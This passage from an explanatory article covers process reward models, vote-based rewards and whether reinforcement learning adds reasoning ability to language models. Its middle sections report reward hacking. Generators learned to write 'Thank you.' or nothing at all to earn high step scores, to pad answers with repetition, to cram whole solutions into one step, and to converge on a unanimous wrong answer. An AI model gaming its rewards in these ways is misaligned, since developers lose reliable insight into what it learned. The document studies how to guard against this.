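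DM-PRM's gains depended on the quality of its step scores. When the researchers replaced Jev with a rule that rewarded any valid, new action that had an effect, the agent learned to look around and examine objects without doing the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM.

Training on good scores can still teach an agent the wrong behaviour. The untrained shopping agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored below average and searching scored above it. With the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. For WebShop, the researchers therefore compared each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. The results in the table use this correction. A developer who applies DM-PRM to a new task may have to find a similar correction. The experiments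 covered only one small generator and two environments.

### When the generator exploits the PRM

DeepSeek decided against using PRMs to train R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels take too much work. Third, the generator learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search, and it cautioned that its failed attempts did not prove the approach can't work.

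Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that part of the problem was the usual way of combining step scores in training, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If four steps score 1, 1, 1 and −1, the first step gets a credit of 2, although the solution is wrong. Training then encourages the high-scoring opening and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. With this rule, the generator learned to discuss problems without solving them, and training collapsed after 25 updates.

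Cheng and colleagues instead credited each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, which gives the first step −1. Training this way without answer keys raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average score on five sets of mathematics problems from 39.5% to 49.3%. Training on answer keys alone gave 48.3%.

This change only delayed the exploitation. After about 270 updates, the PRM's scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The generator had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scored each step without access to later steps, so it could not penalise a harmless opening when no solution followed. In an earlier version of the training, the reward calculation penalised solutions with more steps, so the generator put its whole solution into one very long step.

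Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems made training more stable and raised the average to 53.3%. About 90% of the improvement over the PRM alone came from one test, AMC 2023, where the model solved nine more of the 40 problems. But the same mix gave two other models their best averages, 2 to 3 points above the PRM alone, so the benefit is probably real.

Another run collapsed even with reliable answers. A few long, repetitive solutions ended in the right answer and earned a full reward. Within five updates, the generator was filling its solutions with repetition, and accuracy dropped sharply.

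### Training on votes

Without an answer key or a PRM, developers can reward a solution for agreeing with the majority. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, warn that performance can collapse after long training on such rewards.

The reward allows this because a generator can earn the maximum reward without solving anything. If it answered 0 to every problem, the vote would be unanimous and every solution would get the maximum reward. GRPO would then have no differences in reward to learn from, so the generator would keep answering 0.

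Even so, training on votes often works surprisingly well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each training update changes weights that affect the answers to all problems. If the votes are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects on the weights mostly cancel out, while the effects of correct votes add up. Among 76 problems where the majority was wrong, an update based on votes still made right answers more likely for 82%.

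Random errors in the rewards show why this can work. Suppose the correct reward r is 0 or 1, and each reward has an independent probability ε of being flipped. The expected reward is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Subtracting the average reward removes the constant ε. With 30% of rewards flipped at random, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction. In experiments, random flips of up to 30% also left the direction unchanged. Flipping the same share of rewards by a consistent rule based on solution length made the updates point in the wrong direction.

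A PRM that prefers a certain style on every problem makes consistent errors of this kind, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use as a training reward. Wilson and colleagues found that updates based on votes were closer to those based on answer keys than updates based on a learned reward model were. Training on answer keys still gave better final results than training on votes.

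Vote-based training can also reduce the benefit of later checking. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a PRM chose among 32 solutions to each of 128 problems. The untrained generator scored 60.3%, while generators trained on votes scored about 53%. The trained generators' solutions had become so similar that the PRM had little to choose from.

Formal proof can make vote-based rewards safer. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the most common answer earns a reward only if a formal proof confirms it. When no proof succeeded, rewarding the majority anyway worked worse than plain vote-based training. The paper's own fallback scored 6.1 points higher than that and came within 0.1 points of training with true answers. The method works only where a formal tool can check the answers.

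### Combining step scores with known answers

Even a perfect answer key can reward bad reasoning. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe this with a simple formula. If a share α of solutions have sound reasoning and right answers, and an unsound solution reaches the right answer with probability ε, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α).

Training can therefore raise the reward by making lucky guesses more common. In their sample from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, Claude marked the reasoning as flawed in 26% of the solutions with right answers.

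A simple remedy is to add the PRM's score to the reward, but the generator can then exploit it. Their method, PROF, uses the PRM only to choose which solutions to train on:

1. Sample more solutions than needed, and separate those with right answers from those with wrong ones.
2. Average the PRM's step scores for each solution.
3. Keep the right-answer solutions with the highest averages. From the others, keep either those with the lowest averages or a random selection.
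4. Balance the two groups as evenly as possible, then train with rewards based only on the final answers.

For the apple problem, PROF would ideally keep A, discard B and use C as a bad example. The generator earns no extra reward for a high PRM score, although the PRM still affects what it learns. PROF also discards solutions with only one step or too many, which blocks the trick of putting everything into one step.

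PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter had a modest effect. The flawed share fell from 26% to about 18% among the solutions that remained. Ye and colleagues report that PROF improved reasoning and raised accuracy by almost 2% over standard training with the same amount of computation. The improvement also depended less on a strong PRM than when the PRM's scores were part of the reward.

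### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Training may teach a generator to solve new problems, or it may only raise the probability of solutions the generator could already produce. In the second case, reinforcement learning resembles a permanent version of best-of-N. It avoids repeated sampling, but the original generator's coverage still limits which problems the system can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing coverage before and after training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one set of mathematics problems, the coverage of an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points higher than that of its trained version at 128 samples. In another experiment, accuracy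 with one sample rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while coverage with 256 samples fell.

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in one sample. Training raises that chance to 50% on four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Accuracy with one sample rises from 5% to 40%, but coverage with 256 samples falls from nearly 100% to 80%.

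Yue and colleagues also found that the original models assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the solutions did not use new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions, did increase coverage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Although that comparison measures accuracy rather than coverage, it also suggests that a stronger model can provide solutions that a small model struggles to find by itself.

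One objection is that coverage counts lucky answers, which become more common with more samples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of the original at every number of samples up to 1,024. But this result depends on an automatic judge of the reasoning. Yue and colleagues instead read solutions to very hard GSM8K problems themselves. They found sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the original model had answered correctly at least once, so luck explains little of its coverage there.

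The 2026 results vary by task and training method. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 samples, and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original had failed to solve. This small test covered only one training method, and the paper does not settle whether much longer and more varied training would do better.

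Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights during training on GSM8K. Its accuracy with one sample rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 samples, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge before this training. That is true for most of the problems, but the small rise in coverage doesn't rule out some new ability.

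*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much clearer increase, in a 27-billion-weight model that learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Within 256 samples, coverage was 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier one didn't, and missed 1 that the earlier one had solved. It needed eight samples to exceed the coverage that the earlier model reached with 256.

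New ability may come from combining existing skills, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the generator gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so 256 samples have only an 8% chance of including a right solution. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time. The original generator could have written the same solution, but finding it reliably would have taken an unrealistic number of samples.

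Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which token choices produced the improvement when reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the original's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with "Alright" recovered 35% on its own.

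These results suggest that the original model could already do most of the reasoning but often chose badly at a few important points. However, making its most likely solutions even more likely did not reproduce the gain on AIME, so the training did more than strengthen its existing tendencies.

Reinforcement learning can therefore go beyond selection, but better accuracy with one sample doesn't show that it has. Developers can test this by comparing coverage before and after training, using many samples per problem, and by checking the reasoning when lucky answers are likely.

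### Forgetting

Updating the weights can also make a generator lose abilities. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) calls a problem forgotten if the original model solves it at least once in 256 samples and the trained model never does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the loss matters most on problems the original model solves only occasionally, because repeated sampling helps most there. A system that relies on best-of-N could get worse even as the generator's single-sample accuracy improves.

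A common safeguard is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its original probabilities, but this does not always protect coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, accuracy with one sample stayed about the same, but coverage with 128 samples fell sharply.

Using only some of the trained model's choices may preserve more of the original model's abilities. With 256 samples, the mixture of the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. However, the mixture has to run both models at every token. Developers can also keep the original model and sample some solutions from each, though that adds little when the trained model has lost almost none of those abilities, as in *AuXSpec*.
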